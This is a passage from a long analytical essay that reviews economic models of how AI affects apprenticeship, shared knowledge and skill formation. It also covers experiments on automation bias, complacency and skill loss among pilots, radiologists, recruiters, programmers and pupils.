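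If an AI can produce 30% of an expert's output, the plan doesn't change, because the apprentice starts above that level. If the AI can produce 80%, the master can sell only the remaining 20%. The apprenticeship shrinks to about two years and his profit halves, so he may stop taking apprentices if they are expensive to set up. But if the same AI also doubles an expert's output, his profit is twice what it was before AI. The ratio is then 2.5, so an apprenticeship can do well even when the ratio is below the threshold.

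### Who learns from whom

Automation can leave young workers learning less even if they all keep their jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert in business needs four novices. The 25 best experts then train everyone. If a program takes over half of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only two novices, and the released novices go to the experts ranked 26th to 50th. Output rises immediately, because the program does its tasks better than novices did and more experts are in business. But half of the next generation has learned from weaker experts and will later teach what it learned.

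The long-run growth rate in this model depends on how many novices each expert trains and on how far ahead the best experts are. If skill follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, experts twice as skilled are an eighth as common. Each generation is then 59% more skilled than the last when each expert trains four novices, but only 26% more skilled when each trains two.

This can leave society worse off because novices can't pay for the best teachers. The top experts have more applicants than places, and a novice would pay for a place out of her future earnings if she could. But she has no savings, she can't borrow because a lender can't repossess what she has learned, and her wage can't go below zero. She can offer only her labour, which the program has just made less valuable. The expert therefore cuts training places without considering what the pupils who miss out, and their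 own pupils, would have earned.

Automation instead speeds up growth if it saves the best experts so much time supervising that they take on more projects and, in total, more novices. Technologies that create new junior tasks also speed up growth. Ide thinks early generative AI fits the harmful case better, citing weaker employment among young workers in exposed occupations and anecdotes about graduates joining mid-tier firms. The employment data are weak support for a claim about who teaches young workers, because they don't show where those workers went next.

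### When no single firm can protect learning

A novice in Ide's model can bargain with the expert who trains her, but bargaining doesn't help in the economy that Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*. Workers learn from the range of tasks that their industry leaves to people. One firm's automation hardly changes that range, so the firm ignores the effect on learning. No worker can offer a pay cut big enough to persuade a firm to automate less.

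Workers who have learned enough become managers, who use the same technology to create new tasks. Cheaper technology therefore removes some junior work and adds some. The economy has one steady state if workers can learn only a little from their work, but steady states come in pairs if they can learn a lot. In one steady state of each pair, people stay in junior jobs for a long time because they learn so much there. The large supply of junior workers keeps their wages low, so firms automate little and leave people plenty to learn from. In the other, junior wages are higher, firms automate much more, and people learn little or nothing.

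Total output and a new worker's lifetime welfare are higher in the high-learning state. Profits are about the same in both states, so firms have little reason to prefer either. When the technology gets cheaper, people learn more in the high-learning state, but in the low-learning state learning falls towards zero. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. The model doesn't determine which state an economy ends up in, so it can't predict whether cheaper AI will help or harm.

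Afrouzi and colleagues argue that taxing the technology itself could backfire, because the tax would also discourage managers from creating new tasks. They propose instead to tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidise spending on new ones at the same rate. That rate should be highest when the economy is closest to the trap.

Catrinescu applies Caosun and Aral's equations to juniors and seniors within a single firm. The program first takes over juniors' documented procedures, so the firm needs fewer juniors. Later it covers some of the seniors' work, which juniors can then do with its help at a third of the cost. In the baseline simulation, juniors' share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks that the program doesn't cover, and there are fewer of these every year.

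In Catrinescu's simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Catrinescu assumed the pace of adoption and had no measurement of how fast programs absorb senior staff's knowledge, so the order of events deserves more weight than the dates.

### Knowledge that everyone shares

When a programmer tracks down a rare bug, she fixes her own system and also learns something that would help strangers if she wrote it up. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study what happens when AI takes away her private reason to make the effort.

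A good decision in their model requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as this patient's symptoms. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge and *Y* the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case. *P*(*X*) and *P*(*Y*) are the chances that her estimates are close enough to be useful. In the simplest version, she benefits only if both are, so her expected payoff is

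*P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y*) − *e*^*m*/*m*, with *Y* = *s* + *e* + *a*.

Here *e* is her effort and the last term is its cost, *s* is what she knows about her case without trying, and *a* is the accuracy of the AI's personal advice. General knowledge carries over to the next period according to

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *Le*) + *v*.

*Le* is what everyone's effort adds to general knowledge, and it is larger when people share what they learn more widely. *v* represents knowledge going out of date as new diseases or financial products appear. No single person noticeably affects *X*, so each person considers only her own case when choosing how much effort to make. Better AI advice reduces what she gains from effort, so she puts in less, and general knowledge declines.

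The table shows the end result for one set of invented numbers (*m* = 2, *s* = 0.5, *L* = 10 and *v* = 0.1).

| Accuracy of AI advice, *a* | Own case right | General knowledge right | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 96% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 80% | 92% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 89% | 86% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 98% | 63% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 29% | 0.29 |

People are best off when the AI's accuracy is a little above 2. Beyond that, they understand their own cases better and better but have too little general knowledge to use that understanding. At an accuracy of 10, they are worse off than with no AI.

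General knowledge can also collapse completely. How easily this happens depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When knowledge is already scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. The effort people choose to make falls to a half if the elasticity is 2, a quarter if it is 4 and an eighth if it is 6. Above 4, chosen effort therefore falls faster than the effort needed, and scarce knowledge dwindles to nothing. A society that starts with enough knowledge can avoid this, but more accurate AI raises the amount it needs, and past a certain accuracy every society ends up with none.

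Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve welfare by adding noise to the AI's personal advice. If knowledge is already low, the regulator should withhold the advice completely until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then allow advice up to the accuracy that is best for welfare. Better sharing of what people learn always helps in the model, so it needs no limit.

### Objections to knowledge collapse

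Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect. That is a good reason to doubt a complete collapse in those professions, but the case for intermediate accuracy remains, since the elasticity in the table is only 1.

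They also doubt that anyone could enforce a limit, because no developer wants to make its product worse and a country that leads in AI has little reason to agree to a cap. The field evidence is ambiguous. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis.

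Another objection is that the people in the model are all alike and live for one period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real societies contain older experts who maintain and pass on knowledge for the sake of their apprentices and reputations. AI advice doesn't remove these motives. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI can itself produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures.

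Both objections amount to adding a constant supply of new knowledge, *t*, to *Le* in the second equation. Acemoglu and colleagues do this in their extension on AI-generated data. Knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

In the table's example, people's effort adds about 2.9 units of general knowledge per period when there is no AI. If another source added 1 unit, the long-run payoff would keep rising with the AI's accuracy, towards 0.90, and there would be no case for limiting that accuracy. Even 0.04 units would make perfectly accurate AI no worse than no AI. The amounts would differ with other numbers, but the result is a weak reason to make AI less accurate, because a small outside supply can overturn it.

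The argument therefore depends on whether a supply of experts exists and lasts. Robbins's older experts were once novices, so if Ide and Catrinescu are right about training, the supply of experts will shrink a generation after the number of good training places does.

AI already produces new general knowledge in mathematics, so the assumption that it adds none is false in that field. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI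 released an AI-generated proof the same month that settled how fast computers can multiply very large matrices.

Whether other fields will follow depends largely on how easily people can check the results. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that a counterexample found with AI was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Acemoglu and colleagues had already made an exception in February for proof checking, games and algorithm search, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. A doctor who chooses between two treatments may wait years to find out whether she chose well, and even then she sees only the result of the one she chose. The proofs of 2026 therefore weaken the model most where answers are easy to check, and leave it largely intact in fields like medicine.

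A checked proof can also add more to what is known than to what people understand. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days, as Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Anyone can now rely on the theorem, but understanding why it is true still requires a lot of reading.

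### The data that programs learn from

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the AI's accuracy doesn't depend on how much people know. In Cai (2026), *The AI Skill Trap*, the AI learns from a shared record of workers' past actions, so it becomes less accurate when workers stop thinking for themselves.

Workers in this model try to match their actions to changing conditions, such as a market. A worker who relies on her own judgement adds new information to the record, while one who follows the AI mostly repeats what the record already contains. With Cai's numbers, new information makes up 6.9% of a beginner's unaided action but only 0.17% of an action she takes on the AI's advice. The value of an action to the record depends on the square of this share, so the unaided action is worth about 1,700 times as much. An expert's unaided action is worth about four times as much as a beginner's. Workers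 aren't paid for what they add to the record, so they use AI more than is good for everyone else.

Cai compares the market with an imaginary planner who chooses every worker's AI use to maximise total welfare. The comparison covers two economies, one where new workers arrive with mixed skill levels and one where they all start at the lowest level.

| | Mixed entrants: market | Mixed entrants: planner | Beginners: market | Beginners: planner |
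|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AI use (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Mean skill (about 25 before AI) | 20.3 | 23.8 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Quality of shared data (34.5 before AI) | 22.6 | 28.8 | 18.1 | 27.4 |

In the market, workers split into a skilled group and a group that depends entirely on AI. The planner makes the dependent group smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because rebuilding its members' skills would take longer than a career.

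Once both economies have settled, welfare per period is higher under the planner than in the market, by 5.9% with mixed entrants and 12.3% with beginners. But workers who cut back on AI make worse decisions immediately, while the better skills and data take decades to arrive. Once Cai counts this transition, the gains shrink to 1.5% with mixed entrants and 0.3% with beginners, so the economy with more to gain in the long run gains less overall. The market still does slightly better than the economy did before AI, by 0.3% or 1.1% per period, though not as well as the planner.

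The reason to intervene remains even if the technology improves. If the AI became twenty times as efficient at learning from the record, the market's data would be no better, because workers would add almost nothing new. The planner's long-run gain with beginners would rise to 36.6%, again excluding the transition.

Cai suggests either a tax on AI use that is highest for early- and mid-career workers or rules requiring hands-on work, like those in medical residencies. The tax would be more selective than the general AI tax that Afrouzi and colleagues warn against. But Cai's model has only one kind of task, so it can't show whether the tax would also discourage people from creating new tasks.

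Like Acemoglu and colleagues, Cai makes an exception for fields such as formal mathematics, where AI can generate and check its own data. In other fields, Cai assumes that AI produces very little new information and improves only through workers' data, although in practice developers also improve it with more computing power and better designs. Cai also sets the price of AI at a level where some workers use it heavily and others hardly at all, which helps produce the split.

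The weakest number in the model is the speed at which people learn while using AI. Cai puts it at 25% of the normal speed, based on a few experiments. In one, by Cai's reading, school pupils with ChatGPT learned 83% as much over a month as pupils without it. Cai raises 83% to the twelfth power to get 11% for a year. But a pupil who learns 83% as much every month also learns 83% as much over the year, unless each month's shortfall slows the next month's learning.

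Cai also tried a learning speed of 75%, at which the workforce no longer splits into two groups. The planner still improves long-run welfare, by somewhat less than 10%, because people who follow the AI add little to the shared data even when they learn nearly as fast as everyone else.

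## Experiments on checking and following automated advice

The models so far rest on assumptions about how people behave when a program is usually right. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested some of these assumptions by giving people a program, making it fail and counting how many of the failures people catch.

### Missed failures in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20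 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied.

The gap opened during the session, so this result shows attention changing over time. Some of the routines whose reliability stayed constant had low reliability, which suggests that the constancy was at least part of the cause, not just high reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. They could therefore see the failures, but missed them when they also had to fly an aircraft. Moray and Inagaki argued that whether they should have looked more often is a separate question.

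That experiment had no group working without automation, so Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) added one in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

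Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

Even so, the aid helped overall. On the 88 events where it was right, students with the aid responded correctly to 83, and students without it to 72. On the 12 events where it failed, students with the aid got about 6 right, and those without it about 12. The totals were 89 and 84. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would still improve the total score as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation counts every event equally, though, and in a real cockpit one missed warning can matter more than a hundred routine responses.

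The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who followed more of its wrong instructions tended to agree afterwards that it had let them off-load responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66), although people who have just made mistakes may say this as an excuse.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both kinds of error to too little attention to the raw information. Someone who misses a fault that the automation did not announce has not looked at the gauge. A person following a wrong instruction may not have looked either, or may have looked without taking in what the gauge showed. On this account, complacency and automation bias overlap because they share this cause. The review also reports that experts are affected as well as novices,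 and teams as well as individuals, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

The account fits the 1993 result well, since the lapse disappeared when no other task competed for attention. It fits the results from Skitka's students less well. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than those without it. Their tracking was not significantly better, and they found the work just as hard. They seem not to have put all the attention the aid saved to use.

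### Experienced readers and wrong advice

Radiology is a good field for testing whether expertise protects people from following wrong advice, because radiologists at different career stages can read the same images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of very experienced readers, as the opening section described. Sánchez reports that accuracy fell much more steeply for the others, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

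These figures compare cases where the suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong. The right suggestions presumably helped, so the drop between the two is larger than the harm a wrong suggestion does compared with no suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when reading alone and only 23% with the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the AI.

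The most experienced readers in the mammogram study followed a good deal of wrong advice, while the totals from the aneurysm study show no sign that its most experienced readers followed any. The aneurysm result comes from only 30 readings in each group, so it may have missed a modest effect among the experts. The tasks also differ. A false mark on a scan directs a reader to one place that she can examine, whereas a suggested category for a mammogram leaves her to work out what it was based on. In both studies, wrong advice did the most damage to the least experienced readers.

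### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people pay less attention to a program that is usually right, a better program might lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which this happens and tests it on recruiters.

In the model, a job candidate is either good or not, and the AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. For a good candidate, the density of *s* is

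*f*(*s*) = *as*^(*a*−1),

and for a bad one it is *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1). The number *a* measures the AI's precision: at 1 the score carries no information, and the larger *a* is, the closer good candidates' scores move to 1 and bad candidates' to 0. If a share *p* of candidates are good, the recruiter who sees a score of *s* puts the chance that this one is good at

*ps*^(*a*−1) / [*ps*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)].

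She can then follow the AI's score or study the application herself, which always reveals the truth but lowers her payoff by *C*. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she studies the application only if the chance lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the score.

Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1.

| AI's accuracy on its own | Applications the recruiter studies | Wrong decisions |
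|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The recruiter's decisions are worst when the AI is fairly good, because she trusts it on half the applications and it is wrong on some of those. Her choice is still reasonable by her own standards, since every improvement in the AI leaves her better off once her effort is counted. Only an employer who cares about the decisions and not about her effort would prefer the 75% version to the 85% one.

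Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job, picking out candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international test of adult skills, so he knew every candidate's true score. He told the recruiters roughly how accurate their assigned AI was. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI, with feedback each time. The results cover only the last 32 applications, which were judged without feedback, and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

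| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, although they did not click on significantly more of the information. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counts how confident each recruiter was, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, which is on the border of statistical significance. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for time but overstates the difference in accuracy.

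Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. They scored about 74% because they often overruled it. Based on the figures in the table, they overruled it on 26% of candidates and were right in only about three in ten of those cases. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected 15% of its advice.

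The experiment therefore does not fit the model. In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, so inattention does harm. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, so their own judgement was less reliable than the better AI's advice. They would have done better to rely on that advice more. The model could still hold for work where a careful person reliably beats the program.

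Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and they differed in a few similar ways. Any of these differences could have affected how recruiters used the AI.

Dell'Acqua's comparison of the first 16 scored applications with the last 16 gives little support for his claim that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. In both halves, the advantage over no AI was about three points for the weaker AI and about two for the better AI. If any recruiters became less attentive, they did so during the practice round or before it.

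He also reports that the weaker AI helped mainly the more experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the less experienced. Experienced recruiters gained less than the others from the perfect AI because they were more inclined to decide for themselves, the same tendency that protected the experienced readers of brain scans.

### Chatbots and coding agents

The AI that advised recruiters gave a verdict on each candidate, whereas today's chatbots also give reasons, and people can choose whether to consult them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people on an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p,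 but it costs 5p. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly.

In the first experiment, people with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In the third experiment, paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate thought. They claim more broadly that AI now acts as a third system of thinking alongside those two and influences how both work (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

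The experiment supports the narrower claim better than the larger one. People adopted wrong answers that they could have checked with a minute's arithmetic, but a sensible person in a hurry would also follow a usually correct source without much thought. With effects of this size, access to the assistant helps on average whenever it is right more than about 38% of the time, and current models get questions like these right far more often than that. A high rate of surrender on such questions is therefore weak evidence that people would surrender on a decision that mattered to them.

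Supervising an agent is harder than checking a single answer, because the person has not seen the work being done. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew Python used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it failed an automatic check, with a comment that explained the problem. On the remaining two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. In one of these, code meant to total a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The introduction warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

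Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required check, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases, the participant produced evidence that exposed the defect, for instance by entering a charge and an equal refund and getting a total other than zero. Five of those participants did not understand the evidence, and four understood it but failed to repair the code.

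Participants' confidence was no guide to whether they had caught the defect, since they rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they had missed it. Their skill was a better guide. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The pattern matters for the feedback loop because, if catching a program's errors depends on being able to do the task, someone whose skill fades will also become a worse supervisor, however hard she tries to pay attention.

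Visible failures seemed to make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task that had failed the check, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty (participants fixed the defect 8% of the time in the hardest and 75% in the easiest), so it is very uncertain how quickly alertness faded. The decline is consistent with the 1993 flight simulation, in which a changing routine kept people alert.

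### Relying on a program too little

Dell'Acqua's recruiters were not unusual in overruling good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. The same person can show both, depending on the case, although the statement treats them as separate psychological hazards.

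In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured how radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the probability of each disease, sometimes with the AI's prediction and sometimes without. On average the predictions did not improve their diagnoses, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was unsure.

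Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. First, radiologists give the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence justifies multiplying those odds by 8. She should end up at 2 to 1, or 67%. If she gives the evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by only about 2.8, the square root of 8, and ends up at 41%. Second, radiologists treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own. If both opinions are based on the same shadow, part of the AI's evidence is already in her 20%, and multiplying by the full 8 would count it twice. Because the first error makes her rely on the AI too little and the second makes her rely on it too much, telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first but worsen the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that in most cases it would be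 better to have either the radiologist or the AI read the X-ray alone than to have the radiologist read it with the AI's help.

The widest survey of such results, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining the two led to losses where the AI alone outperformed people and gains where people alone outperformed the AI. Results were also better for tasks that involved creating something than for tasks that involved making a decision.

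This kind of shortfall can come from following bad advice or refusing good advice, and the average does not distinguish the two. The shortfall was worst where the AI was stronger, so refusing good advice probably explains much of it. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. Programs have since overtaken people on many more tasks, so if people still overrule them as often, doing so now harms results more.

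### Planted failures and real ones

Experimenters make programs fail so often because studying rarer errors would take too long. If a screening program wrongly cleared 2 women in every 1,000, a radiologist would have to read 6,000 examinations to encounter 12 wrong suggestions, the number in Dratsch's study. That would take 35 hours at 21 seconds per examination, the average reading time without AI in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*.

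The total harm measured in these experiments is likely to exceed that in everyday use because the experiments include so many errors. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main part of Dratsch's test, and four of the six programming tasks contained a defect. The share of failures that people miss is a more useful measure, but it can understate the problem because people who frequently encounter failures have a reason to stay alert. After seeing their results halfway through, one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A programmer whose agent has been right for a month has no such warning and may miss more than 60% of hidden defects.

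Making disease more common in a test set also changes how radiologists read it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than normal screening would include. Even without AI, they caught markedly more of the cancers and raised markedly more false alarms than the radiologists who had first screened the same women. AI support reduced the share of cancers they caught by 7%, raised the share of healthy women they correctly cleared by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. Readers who expect more cancers raise more false alarms that AI could help them avoid, so the same AI might well reduce false alarms less in ordinary screening.

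Few of these experiments show whether reliance changes over time. The results for Skitka's students, Dratsch's radiologists and Shaw and Nave's participants are averages over one set of tasks, which would look the same whether people had always relied on the program that much or had just begun to. In the 1993 simulation, attention fell within 20 minutes. The programmers improved, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. The fall in attention was far too quick to be a loss of skill, and neither experiment could have detected such a loss because the program stayed on throughout.

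## Experiments on skill after the program is taken away

To measure a loss of skill, researchers give some people a program, take it away, and then test them alongside people who never had it. Most recent randomised trials of this kind used AI chatbots, and their results conflict.

### Two tutors in a Turkish school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial of AI tutors with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising mathematics. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chat interface much like ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4. The rest had a guarded tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints rather than answers, along with the correct solutions and teachers'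 notes on common mistakes.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Pupils with the unrestricted tutor scored 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks alone, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the textbook classes averaged 0.321 out of 1. Pupils who had used the unrestricted tutor scored 0.054 (17%) less, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%. For the guarded tutor, the difference was only 0.004, with an interval from 9% worse to 7% better. The guarded tutor largely avoided the harm, but its users' much better practice scores didn't lead to better exam scores.

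When Bastani and colleagues asked the unrestricted tutor "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. They argue that the main problem was pupils using it as a crutch, because its errors of logic greatly lowered practice scores but had little measurable effect on the matching exam problems. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss was 0.035 for problems the tutor always got right, with a standard error of 0.027, so on this evidence alone, a tutor that made no mistakes might have done no harm.

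Pupils with the unrestricted tutor did not think they had learned less, whereas Caosun and Aral's worker would have known.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

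Programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than those who had not, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010). The groups were small, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster on average, although four without it ran out of time and none with it did.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference. If so, the assistant weakened the skill that people need most for checking its code.

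They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
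| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows did about as well as programmers without AI. But people chose their own way of working, and a programmer who already partly understands the subject may ask about concepts because she can do the rest herself. The table therefore doesn't show that the people in the bottom rows would have learned more by asking different questions.

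### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested fractions and reading comprehension, skills that most adults already have, in three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem's solution. The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had been given the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others (a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.69). They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

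Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems in that experiment, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. For the second experiment, with 667 people, they screened everyone beforehand on unaided problems. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the others (0.20 standard deviations, interval 0.03 to 0.36), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, with 201 people answering reading questions, the scores were 76% against 89% (0.42 standard deviations, interval 0.11 to 0.73), and the AI group skipped 8% of questions against 1%.

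This AI had the right answers, so its mistakes can't explain the losses, though mistakes might explain those in the Turkish school. Skipping can explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Pay also didn't depend on the answers, and people may persist more when their job depends on it.

People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Those without AI had just done a dozen refresher problems, while many of those with AI had not, and some of those with AI may also have been less willing to try. The result is therefore more like a lapse of attention over minutes than a loss of skill over months. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and AI more tempting next time. This feedback loop would not require any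 loss of skill. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had used it mainly for hints solved 76%. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89%, while people who had no access to the AI solved 77%. An AI they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though their scores on the easy screening problems were similar. People who ask for hints could differ from people who ask for answers in the same way.

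### Students who learned more with AI

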